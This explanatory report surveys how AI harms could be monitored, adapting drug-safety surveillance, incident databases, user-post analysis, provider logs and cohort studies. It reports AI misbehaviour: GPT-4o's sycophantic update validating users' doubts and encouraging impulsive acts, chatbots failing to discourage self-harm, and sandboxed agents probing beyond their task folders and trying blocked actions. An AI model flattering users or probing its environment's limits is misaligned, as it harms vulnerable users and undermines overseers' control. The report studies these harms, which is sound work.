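No public system collects reports on AI products the way drug regulators do for medicines. Most of the public record comes from journalism. People submit news articles and other documents to the AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, and human editors decide what to include. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to sort clusters of news articles. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) puts the database at over 1,600 reports and the monitor at over 17,000 incidents.

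Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six steps a harm must pass to get into such a database. Someone has to detect it, attribute it to AI, record it and disclose it, and the report then has to reach the database and be judged within its scope. Because the chances multiply, a harm with a 90% chance of passing each step has a 53% chance of getting in, while one with a 30% chance at each step has less than one chance in 1,000. Mengesha and colleagues expect a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in the US to pass easily. As an example of a harm that wouldn't, they describe a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No applicant can afford to sue, and no journalist writes about the model before its owner replaces it.

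The sources of these reports further limit what the databases record. Of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, most of whom send in whatever they happen to read. The OECD monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so it can count later coverage of the same event as a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched a US sample from the monitor for chatbots and self-harm and found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three individual cases remained.

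### Estimating harm and exposure separately

A count of AI incidents can rise because people report more of them, because more people use AI, or because each use has become more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues try to separate these explanations. Their method starts with the analyst writing a precise question in the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" S is the subject at risk, O is the opportunity for harm, R is the event to count, and T is the timeframe.

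The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two successive periods. Tier 1 evidence is a direct measurement from an authoritative source. Tier 2 combines partial sources and proxies, with incident databases as a lower limit on harm. Tier 3 is a range from experts. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst moves to tier 4 and abstains. Otherwise, the analyst divides harm by exposure to get a rate and uses the two trends to assign the question to one of four trajectories.

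| Trajectory | Harm per exposure | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising or flat |
| Mitigating | Falling or flat | Rising |
| Concentrating | Rising or flat | Falling |
| Receding | Falling | Falling or flat |

In their main worked case, Mengesha and colleagues ask in how many conversations a year a US user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the AI encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. A language model searching the AI Incident Database counted two cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, an apparent increase of at least 5,000-fold. Three of the 12 entries for 2025 are composites, meaning they describe a general problem instead of one event. Two of these composites account for almost the whole increase: a statement by OpenAI on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and an assessment of chatbot personas that seem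 designed to promote harm.

For a better estimate, Mengesha and colleagues started from OpenAI's report that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. They applied that share to all US chatbot users, whose weekly number they estimate grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. This gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then multiplied the number of conversations by the share of undesired replies in OpenAI's tests, which they took to be about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

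Harm per exposure, 2024 ≈ 2.4 million / 4 million = 60%

Harm per exposure, 2025 ≈ 4 million / 12 million ≈ 33%

Harm grew by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure grew by a factor of 3, so the trajectory is classified as mitigating, even though the estimated number of bad conversations rose by 1.6 million. In a simulation that allows for errors in the estimates, the mitigating classification has a weight of 58.6%, unclassifiable 31.6% and escalating 9.8%.

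The result depends on OpenAI's data more than the medium confidence rating implies. The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by OpenAI's share of undesired replies, so the fall from 60% to 33% only reflects OpenAI's test results, weighted by the growth in users. Those tests covered only ChatGPT and used challenging conversations, so 60% may be too high for ordinary ones. The incident databases contributed almost nothing. Mengesha and colleagues accept that measuring such diffuse and private harms requires surveys and data from providers.

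The method works better on self-driving cars, whose makers must by law report crashes. Reported crashes in the US rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. For self-driving cars, the simulation gives mitigating a weight of 91%.

### Judging the phase of a harm

Comparing two years can miss a spike that comes and goes within one of them. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, work month by month and place each type of harm in one of six phases: no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic without effective controls, endemic but mitigated, and rare and mitigated. Before assigning a phase, their procedure corrects for reporting delays, divides by a measure of exposure and adjusts for media attention.

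Abraham and colleagues used self-driving cars to test how much media reports reveal. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days, so its records give a nearly complete count to compare with the AI Incident Database. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12. When the researchers assigned phases to each series separately, the phases agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The database had no incidents in more than half of the months, while California recorded at least one collision in every month.

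Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts must interpret the record. They used their knowledge of the industry to identify, from the database, the company Cruise's arrival on California's roads in 2022 and its departure in 2023, both of which changed the public's exposure to risk from driving. This is a weak test of expert judgement because they had already analysed the official collision data.

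There is no official count of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. Abraham and colleagues measured exposure by the popularity of deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub. Their adjusted series rises in March 2022, about a year before the surge in raw counts, and stays high for 43 months. The automatic rules classified this period as endemic and mitigated. They changed "mitigated" to "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any outside measure had lastingly reduced the risk. The part of the label that matters most to a regulator therefore came from human judgement, although the statistics could date the change.

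### Complaints about one system

News databases collect stories about many systems, which makes it hard to learn how any one of them behaves. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes something closer to the vaccine database. People affected by a particular AI system would report their experiences, an administrator would analyse the reports together over time, and certain patterns would lead to action. The administrator could be the provider, an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, or an outsider. The paper contrasts this with the US consumer finance regulator's complaint database, which forwards each complaint to the company concerned. The company must respond to that customer, but nobody has to act on a pattern across thousands of complaints.

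The main example is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was validating doubts and encouraging impulsive actions, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the earlier version.

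Before release, the new model had done well in automated tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. Collecting more such ratings might have made the problem worse, because users who are satisfied with a flattering answer don't report it as a harm.

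Dai, Raji and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts on Twitter crudely aggregated reports by showing that many users had the same complaint. OpenAI mentions user feedback only as one of several signals it was watching. The episode was unusually easy to detect because the change was sudden, affected users of every kind and produced screenshots that people enjoyed sharing. OpenAI could also reverse the change in a day.

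Around the same time, people on the discussion site Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of talking to ChatGPT. National magazines covered the stories, but no comparable reversal followed. Dai, Raji and colleagues think this may be partly because Reddit threads and magazine features describe individual cases, which are easier to dismiss as exceptions than a count would be. There was also no single update to undo.

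### Finding slow changes in public posts

Analysts can aggregate users' posts themselves. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied 137,154 posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum between December 2022 and November 2025. The shares of posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and about feeling attached to it both began to grow soon after GPT-4o appeared in May 2024.

They also built a monitoring method, PuLSE, and ran it on the old posts as if they were arriving day by day. It tests whether a topic has grown beyond a set multiple of its earlier average. PuLSE's tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, whereas a CUSUM chart will eventually raise one if it runs for long enough. PuLSE would have detected the rise in emotional engagement by October 2024, six months before the sycophancy episode.

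This is the best evidence so far that public posts can reveal a slow change in how people use AI, though it doesn't establish that the change was harmful. One in five of the posts about therapy alone was also a personal story about ChatGPT's positive effects. The forum also had no usage data to compare the posts against, and as questions about basic use became rarer, every other topic's share would have risen somewhat even if its number of posts had stayed the same. Posts overrepresent strong feelings, too. In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30% of the forum's complaints about it involved emotional engagement, while companionship and social-emotional topics made up 1.9% of ChatGPT messages in an OpenAI study.

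Rowe and colleagues used a language model to search 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums between January 2025 and June 2026, and kept 575,000 that seemed to describe harm from AI. They then used automated analysis to sort these into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The largest category, at 45% of the posts, is user frustration, much of it about routine faults.

Rowe and colleagues checked the filter by examining 50 posts it had kept and 50 it had rejected. Their results imply that 35 of the kept posts and one of the rejected posts concerned AI harm. They report that the filter therefore found 97% of the relevant posts, but that figure holds only for the sample, because in the full collection the filter rejected about nine times as many posts as it kept. If one in 50 of those rejections was a mistake, the filter found only about 80% of the relevant posts and missed about 100,000.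 This estimate is uncertain because it rests on a single mistaken rejection.

The method quickly detects sudden changes. Posts about grief for a lost AI companion rose within days when OpenAI first replaced GPT-4o in August 2025 and again when it retired the model in February 2026. The method also detects slower trends that people notice in their own lives, such as a growing share of posts about managers who overestimate what AI can do. But over 70% of the posts concern harm to the person writing, and environmental damage appears too rarely to have its own category. Someone whose asthma gets worse near a gas-fired power station has little reason to mention it on a forum about chatbots.

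## Usage logs and linked outcome records

Active surveillance means searching existing records for signs of harm instead of waiting for people to suspect a product and report it. For example, someone whose asthma gets worse near a power station may never report it, but the hospital that treats them keeps a record. Active surveillance is most developed in medicine, where the same records often show both what a person took and what happened to them afterwards.

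### How Sentinel works

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, runs a surveillance system called Sentinel. Many of its records come from health insurers. Insurers pay for both prescriptions and hospital stays, so their billing data show who took a medicine, when they took it and which illnesses followed. The data also include people who took the medicine and stayed well, so investigators can calculate what share of users became ill, which they can't do from voluntary reports alone. According to the Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel*, the system is gathering new data on about 138.7 million people.

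These records stay with the organisations that hold them, which helps protect patients' privacy. The Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works* calls these organisations data partners. Each one converts its records into a common format, so that a filled prescription looks the same in every database. The FDA designs a study, and an operations centre sends every relevant partner the same program. The partners run it on their own records and return results without identifying details, and the centre combines these results for the FDA. For example, an insurer might report 40 strokes among 20,000 new users of a drug without sending anyone a patient's file.

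Sentinel completed 784 analyses between 2016 and December 2025, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the minutes of a meeting with drug companies. These analyses contributed to 12 changes to drug labels and one product withdrawal. Sentinel can't answer every question, which the FDA attributes mostly to gaps in methods and the limits of billing data. *Developing a Standardized and Reusable Method to Link Distributed Health Plan Databases* notes that Sentinel and similar systems often don't systematically record deaths or their causes. A patient who dies suddenly at home may stop appearing in the data.

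### Testing again as data arrive

Analysts who want to test for harm each time new records arrive can use the CUSUM chart or the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), which drug and vaccine monitors often use. MaxSPRT compares two explanations for the number of cases so far. One is that the product has no effect, and the other is that it multiplies the risk by whatever factor best fits the data. An older test by the statistician Abraham Wald, described in *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, requires analysts to fix that factor in advance. *Sequential Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* warns that the test's results are very sensitive to this choice.

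Let c be the number of cases observed and μ the number expected if the product is harmless. If cases occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the best-fitting value for the factor by which the product multiplies the expected number is c/μ. The test statistic, called the log-likelihood ratio (LLR), is the logarithm of how many times as probable the data are with that factor as with no effect.

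LLR = c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ) if c is greater than μ, and 0 otherwise

For a single test on a large sample, an LLR above about 1.35 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false positive. But analysts might apply that threshold continuously from the day a product goes on sale, and the first case might arrive when they expected only 0.1 cases by then.

LLR = 1 × ln(1/0.1) − (1 − 0.1) = 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40

A single case this early is enough to raise an alarm. The chance of one is nearly 10% even if the product is harmless, so the risk of a false alarm is already about twice what the analysts intended, and it grows with further testing. To hold the total risk at 5% until the expected number of cases reaches ten, they need a threshold of about 3.5. When the expected number reaches ten, it then takes 20 cases to raise an alarm, whereas a single test at the end would have needed only 16.

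*Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains that analysts calculate the threshold before surveillance begins, using the number of tests they plan and the amount of data they expect at each. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that such methods also assume data from earlier tests will not change, which is a problem if insurers submit or correct claims months late.

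*Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) tested MaxSPRT on past data from nine US health plans. The method raised an alarm for four of five known drug harms, 13 to 39 months after surveillance began. It raised none for the two drug and outcome pairs with no known link, but two pairs are far too few to estimate how often it would raise false alarms in routine use.

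### Searching for an unsuspected outcome

MaxSPRT tests an outcome chosen in advance, while tree-based scanning searches thousands of diagnoses at once. The scan uses a classification that branches from broad groups, such as diseases of the digestive system, down to specific conditions. At every branch, the program compares the observed and expected numbers of cases.

This helps when an effect is spread over several related diagnoses. Suppose a drug damages the liver, and doctors record the damage under five different codes. Each code has seven cases where four were expected, which gives an LLR of only 0.9. The branch containing all five codes has 35 cases where 20 were expected, which gives an LLR of 4.6.

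The program must also account for the number of branches it has searched, since some will score high by chance. It generates perhaps 999 artificial data sets in which the drug has no effect, and finds the highest score in each. The highest score in the real data counts as a signal only if it exceeds about 95% of those. Because the artificial data sets contain the same overlapping branches, this method is less conservative than a Bonferroni correction, which treats each branch as a separate test.

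The FDA calls this open-ended searching signal identification. The December 2025 minutes describe it as routine in Sentinel but report that it had covered only eight products. A similar search for diffuse harms from AI would first need a classification of outcomes comparable to medicine's diagnosis codes, which already existed because hospitals use them for billing.

### Checking a method on harmless cases

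Linked records of drug use and illness are still subject to confounding, because people who take a medicine differ from people who don't. A self-controlled design reduces the problem by comparing each person with themselves at another time. Genes, childhood and most habits are the same in both periods, so they can't explain a difference in illness between the two. The design doesn't remove confounding by things that change over time. For example, someone may start taking a painkiller because of an illness that also raises their risk of a heart attack.

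Changes in record-keeping can bias the results of any study design. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early test of US surveillance on two vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Researchers expected the older, whole-cell vaccine to cause more seizures in children than the newer, acellular one, but the newer one appeared to cause more. The recorded seizure rate had been changing greatly over time, most likely because the participating sites had become better at collecting data. The sites would therefore have recorded more seizures after the newer vaccine even if it had caused none.

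The researchers noticed only because they knew roughly what the answer should be. Negative controls make this check systematic. They are outcomes the product can't plausibly cause, or products that can't plausibly cause the outcome. If heavy users of a chatbot appear to get appendicitis more often than light users, the comparison is probably flawed, and its result for depression deserves less trust.

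Empirical calibration uses many negative controls to estimate how far off a method's estimates tend to be. Investigators usually work with the logarithm of the rate ratio, which is zero when there is no effect. Suppose they run the same analysis on 50 negative controls, and the estimates centre on 0.1 instead of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2 beyond what chance explains. The product under study has an estimated rate ratio of 1.5, which is 0.405 on the log scale, with a standard error of 0.1.

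Usual test: 0.405 / 0.1 = 4.05

Calibrated test: (0.405 − 0.1) / √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 1.36

The usual test's statistic is far above the threshold of 1.96, while the calibrated test's statistic is below it. With errors of this size, the usual test would wrongly flag about 43% of harmless products instead of 5%. With a hundred times as much data, the standard error would fall to 0.01 and the usual test would flag about 93% of harmless products, because it would detect the bias more reliably.

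*Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* combines calibration with MaxSPRT, because MaxSPRT's higher threshold accounts for repeated tests but doesn't correct bias. Calibration works well only if the negative controls have roughly the same biases as the question under study. As a negative control, appendicitis would reveal little about bias that arises because lonely people seek out chatbots, since loneliness doesn't cause appendicitis. In November 2025 the FDA had two projects on negative controls under way in Sentinel, both due to finish by the end of fiscal year 2027.

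### Could records have exposed Vioxx earlier?

Merck sold Vioxx, its brand of the painkiller rofecoxib, in the US from May 1999 to September 2004. It withdrew the drug after a randomised trial in patients with bowel polyps showed that it increased the risk of heart problems. Voluntary reports were poorly suited to revealing this earlier, because almost a million Americans a year went to hospital with a heart attack and a doctor could usually blame age, smoking or diet. *The Tell-Tale Heart* (Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues, 2007) considers it very unlikely that a doctor in the early 2000s would have connected a heart attack with the drug and reported it.

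Brownstein and colleagues ran a CUSUM chart on past monthly heart attack admissions at two Boston hospitals, with 1997 and 1998 as the baseline. The chart first raised an alarm in January 2000, eight months after Vioxx went on sale, when admissions were 9.3% above expected. A lasting rise began that November and ended in October 2004, a month after Vioxx was withdrawn. Admissions for three comparison conditions, including appendicitis and pneumonia, didn't follow the same pattern, which makes it less likely that the hospitals had simply become busier.

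The first alarm is weaker evidence than it looks. The chart's threshold allowed a false alarm every 50 months on average, or roughly a one-in-five chance in any given year. The rise in admissions, which were 18.5% higher while Vioxx was on sale, also seems too large for the drug alone to explain. Americans filled about 25 million Vioxx prescriptions in 2001. If each lasted a month, some two million people were taking it at any time, less than 1% of the population. Even if 5% of the people likely to have a heart attack took it, and it raised their risk by 83%, heart attacks would have risen by only about 4%. Celecoxib, a similar drug also on sale, may have added to the rise, but something else probably did too, such as a change in how doctors diagnosed heart attacks.

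The figure of 83% comes from *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real-World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026), which linked prescriptions to illness in individual patients, using UK records of people who took the drug between 1999 and 2004. It is the result of a case-crossover analysis, a self-controlled design that compares a person's exposure in the three months before a heart attack or another major cardiovascular event with their exposure in other three-month periods. The paper also reports a case-control analysis, which matched 3,218 users who had such an event with 10,745 who hadn't and found that current use was associated with an 18% higher risk than past use.

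Moslemzadeh and colleagues then repeated both analyses using only the first year of data, then the first two years, and so on. The drug was on sale for five years, but the case-crossover analysis would have detected the risk after two and the case-control analysis after three.

The earlier date comes from the case-crossover analysis, which relies on the more doubtful assumption. When use of a product is growing, people are more likely to be using it in a recent period than in an earlier one, whether or not it harms them. Unless the analysis corrects for that growth, the growth can look like an effect of the product. After two years, the analysis estimated the risk at nearly four times normal (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 8.3), and the estimate halved once all the data were included. Any self-controlled study of AI would have the same problem while adoption is growing. Both Vioxx studies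 also benefited from hindsight, because the investigators already knew which drug and outcome to examine.

### What AI providers' logs contain

AI providers record exposure in detail through logs, which are time-stamped records of what a system did and for whom, and can include every word of a conversation. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues introduced Clio, a tool that Anthropic uses to study conversations in bulk while protecting users' privacy. A language model describes each conversation, software groups similar descriptions, and a model summarises each group so that researchers can read the summaries instead of the transcripts.

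*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) used Clio to study disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. The paper defines disempowerment as holding inaccurate beliefs, making value judgements that aren't authentically one's own, or acting against one's own values. A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, an assistant might confirm a user's delusion that the government is following them, or write every message the user sends to a partner.

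About 1,100 conversations in the sample, or 0.076%, had severe potential to distort someone's view of reality. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these daily. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those on software development.

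A small language model first discarded irrelevant conversations, and in tests it kept almost 90% of the relevant ones. A larger model then rated severity on a four-level scale, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This standard is lenient, since it counts as agreement when a human rates a conversation moderate and the model rates it severe. It is especially lenient for rare categories. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076% rated severe. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

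OpenAI's figure of 0.15% for signs of suicidal planning or intent is a share of weekly users, not of conversations, so it isn't comparable with these rates. If someone has 20 conversations in a week and mentions suicide in one of them, the rate for that person is 100% when counted by user but 5% when counted by conversation.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence of resulting harm. They found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs, and often acted on them, in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that users had taken actions they regretted in 0.018%. In one group of conversations, people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to say that the words had not felt like their own. The method can detect such harm only if the person returns to the same conversation and mentions it, so it would miss someone who ends a friendship on Claude's advice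 and never brings it up there. Sharma and colleagues therefore regard the rates as a likely lower bound, although classification errors could also make them too high.

User ratings are a poor substitute for outcome records. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Conversations with moderate or severe potential also appeared to become more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. New Claude models had come out shortly before, but Sharma and colleagues can't say what caused the rise. People may have become more willing to confide in the assistant. Fewer people may also have submitted ratings to complain about simple mistakes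 as models made fewer of them, which would increase the share of every other kind of rated conversation.

### Counting the tools that agents can use

Conversation logs are less informative about agents, because an agent's effects depend on what it can do outside the conversation. *How are AI agents used?*, by Stein of the UK AI Security Institute, examined 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. All use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to other software. A language model sorted them into tools for reading data, tools for analysing it, and tools for taking action, such as sending an email or transferring money.

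Action tools grew from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. Software development and other computing work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads. Most action tools were for medium-stakes work, such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions were growing fast. The institute tried out the method with the UK's financial authorities. Fourteen human checkers each labelled 100 tools and agreed with the model's three-way sorting 81% of the time.

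The trend is probably real, but downloads are a poor measure of use. Someone may install a tool only to try it, and download counts don't record how often an agent called it. Stein could match download figures to only 3,854 of the 19,388 software packages that contain the tools, and those figures leave out the ready-made connections in consumer chatbots. A regulator could still use such counts as an early warning of where exposure is growing, but not to find out whether a payment went to the wrong person.

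### Joining the two kinds of record

Sentinel can connect exposure to outcome because one insurer pays for both the drug and the hospital stay. No comparable payer links chatbot use to the divorce, debt or depression that may follow it. An AI provider knows what its system told a user but seldom learns what the user did next. The hospital or bank that sees the outcome usually doesn't know which assistant the person used. Many people also use several assistants, so one provider's log understates their exposure. Logs also omit people who never use AI but wait longer for benefits because others do.

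The gap is smallest where one organisation both deploys an AI system and sees the results, as when a bank uses AI to assess loans and later learns who repaid them. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes a standard record for settings like this, where a professional consults an AI system. Four of its eight fields hold the task, the AI's recommendation, the AI's reasons and a rating of how serious an error would be. Two more hold a second AI system's scores for whether the recommendation follows the organisation's policy and whether evidence supports the reasons. The last two show whether the professional overrode the AI and what they decided instead.

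Tempest-Walters tested the scoring on 19 fictional rheumatology cases, each with treatment plans from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of specialists. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored all 57 plans twice. It gave the same policy score 84% of the time and the same evidence score 81% of the time, which is good consistency but little evidence of accuracy. It rated the specialists slightly below GPT-4 on evidence, at 1.95 against 2.11 out of 3. Tempest-Walters attributes this to the specialists' brief explanations and their use of evidence from outside the guideline Gemini was checking against. An organisation that relied on the score could discourage sound practice.

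The framework would let investigators combine records from many organisations, as Sentinel's common format does for the FDA, but it does not supply the outcomes. Tempest-Walters leaves the link between scores and later harm to future research, and plans to test the scores against outcomes instead of overrides, because seeing a low score may by itself lead professionals to override the AI.

Even a well-validated score would detect diffuse harm poorly, because it measures one output at a time. To notice a growing queue at the benefits office, investigators would need the office's waiting times and a count of the claims that AI assistants had drafted.

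## Studies that follow people or agents over time

In a cohort study, investigators choose a population, measure each member's exposure, and record what happens to everyone over months or years. Starting in 1976, married nurses aged 30 to 55 in the US Nurses' Health Study answered a questionnaire every two years. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, by the epidemiologists Shu Jiang and Graham Colditz, cites the study's analysis of smoking and stroke, which covered 118,539 women and 908,447 person-years. A person-year is one person followed for one year, and dividing the number of strokes by the total person-years gives the stroke rate.

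AI providers' logs cover only people who use AI. Parikh and colleagues write that studying AI's effects on health from these logs is like studying smoking using only data on people who buy cigarettes. A cohort can include people who never use AI, and investigators can keep following people after they stop using it, when the logs no longer record them.

Following people over time also helps show which of two linked changes came first. In a survey of older adults in Guangzhou, *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that people who used AI for company were less lonely than others, but that among those users, the more emotionally dependent were lonelier. The survey measured everything at the same time, so it can't show whether dependence made people lonelier or loneliness made them more dependent.

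### Personal and ambient exposure

Parikh and colleagues borrow the idea of ambient exposure from air pollution research, where it means the concentration of a pollutant in shared air. Personal exposure is the amount one person breathes in. For AI, personal exposure is direct use that someone chooses, such as asking a chatbot about a symptom. Non-users in a cohort still have ambient exposure, so comparing them with users measures only what personal use adds.

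People also use AI for different purposes. In a survey of 1,163 US adults that Parikh and colleagues analysed, 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. About 30% of Black adults used AI for health, compared with 16% of white adults and 9% of Hispanic adults, though some of these groups were small. Researchers who recorded only whether people used AI would treat checking symptoms and making pictures as the same exposure. Parikh and colleagues therefore want cohort studies to record which AI tools people have access to, which they use, how much, for what, and how much they depend on them.

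The survey didn't measure health outcomes, and Parikh and colleagues know of no nationally representative survey that links them to AI use. Following the same respondents over time would not be enough to study uncommon illnesses. If an illness affects 1% of people a year, a cohort of 1,163 would have only about 12 new cases annually.

### A cohort for adolescent depression

Parikh and colleagues give the example of a study testing whether prolonged chatbot use causes depression in adolescents. Investigators would recruit people aged 13 to 17 who had never been diagnosed with depression, so that any episode during the study would be new. They would measure chatbot use for 12 months with questionnaires, and also with app-usage logs because people misjudge their own digital habits. The outcome would be a clinical diagnosis of depression or a score of at least 11 on the PHQ-A, a depression questionnaire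 for adolescents. They would also record earlier mental health, family income and education, social media use and friendships, since each could affect both chatbot use and depression.

Such a study would have to be large. If 8% of light users and 9% of heavy users became depressed within a year, detecting the difference would require about 12,200 adolescents per group, based on the formula for comparing two rates.

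Mood is harder to adjust for than family income because it changes during the study. A low mood in March may result from chatbot use in February and lead to heavier use in April. Ignoring the March mood leaves confounding in the estimate, but comparing only people with the same March mood removes any effect that February's use had by lowering mood, which is part of what analysts want to measure.

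The marginal structural model, one of the methods Parikh and colleagues recommend, handles this by weighting participants differently. Suppose that of 100 adolescents with low mood, 80 go on to use the chatbot heavily and 20 lightly. Analysts count each heavy user 1.25 times and each light user five times, so that both groups have a total weight of 100. They do the same for adolescents in a better mood. In the weighted data, mood no longer predicts later use, so analysts can compare heavy with light use without holding mood constant. The method corrects only for factors the investigators measured.

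Weighting can't correct for changes in the chatbot during a year-long study. The chatbot adapts to each user, and its provider may replace the model halfway through. If the old model caused depression and the new one doesn't, a single estimate for the whole year will be wrong for both. Investigators who know which model each participant used on each date can analyse the two periods separately, but each period will have fewer cases. They also have to allow for delayed effects, because an episode of depression that begins after the update may result from use before it.

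### Agents as the cohort

Jiang and Colditz use the cohort design to study agents. Each agent stands in for a person, its model for genes, and the number of tasks it has completed for age. They assign the tasks but not the behaviour they want to study, because they argue that an agent instructed to be curious shows obedience and not necessarily curiosity.

Jiang and Colditz's safety cohort had 200 agents, built on nine models from five developers. Each agent worked through the same 18 data-analysis tasks in an isolated computing environment, for a total of 3,600 tasks. The instructions listed the files each task needed. Jiang and Colditz counted an agent as curious if it opened any other file in the task folder, which happened in 23% of tasks. They counted it as probing if it went beyond the folder, for example by searching the system or trying something the environment blocked, which happened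 in 18% of tasks.

An agent that had already been curious during a task had 1.96 times the odds of going on to probe as one that had not (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55). The estimate adjusts for the model, the task and how far into the task the agent was. If curiosity causes probing, preventing curiosity might avoid about a quarter of probing events.

The interval is wide for a study of 3,600 tasks because repeated tasks by the same agent add much less information than tasks by new agents. All 641 tasks with probing came from 72 of the 200 agents, an average of about nine each.

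In the reliability cohort, 106 agents completed 2,120 tasks. The exposure was a good habit, looking at the data before deciding how to analyse them. Agents failed 30% of tasks, either by giving a wrong answer or by giving none. Each increase of one standard deviation in how often an agent had looked at the data first on earlier tasks was associated with lower odds of failing the next one (odds ratio 0.82, 95% confidence interval 0.67 to 0.98). Even when two agents with the same model did the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs.

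Jiang and Colditz also report changes as agents completed more tasks. Agents showed curiosity in 32% of the first six tasks and 19% of the later twelve, while probing stayed at 17% to 19%. In the reliability cohort, checking fell from 83% of the first ten tasks to 68% of the last ten. These trends are hard to interpret because every agent did the tasks in the same order. Agents may have changed with experience, or the later tasks may have given them less reason to look around or check.

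Jiang and Colditz acknowledge that a sandbox can't show how often deployed agents probe, because deployed agents have different tasks, tools and instructions. A sandbox also has no bystanders, so nobody outside it lost money or waited longer because of the agents' probing and wrong answers. Detecting diffuse harm would require following deployed agents together with the people and institutions they affect.

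The sandbox makes experiments easy. Investigators could block the unneeded files for a random half of the agents and see whether those agents probe less. This would test whether opening the files leads to probing or whether some agents are more inclined to do both.

### Assigning exposure at random

Random assignment deals with confounding because chance alone decides who gets which exposure. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial with 981 people, who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. They randomly assigned participants to one of nine combinations of chatbot mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and conversation type (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They then measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use.

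The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. An earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, reported some differences between conditions, so press coverage from that spring may be out of date. A small effect is still possible, because with about 327 people for each type of voice or text, a simple comparison of two types has 80% power only for differences of at least 0.22 standard deviations. Other trials are smaller. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) had 183 participants, and comparing two equal groups from a sample of that size could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

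People in the four-week trial who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. But Fang and colleagues didn't assign how much each person used it, so people who were already lonelier may have used it more.

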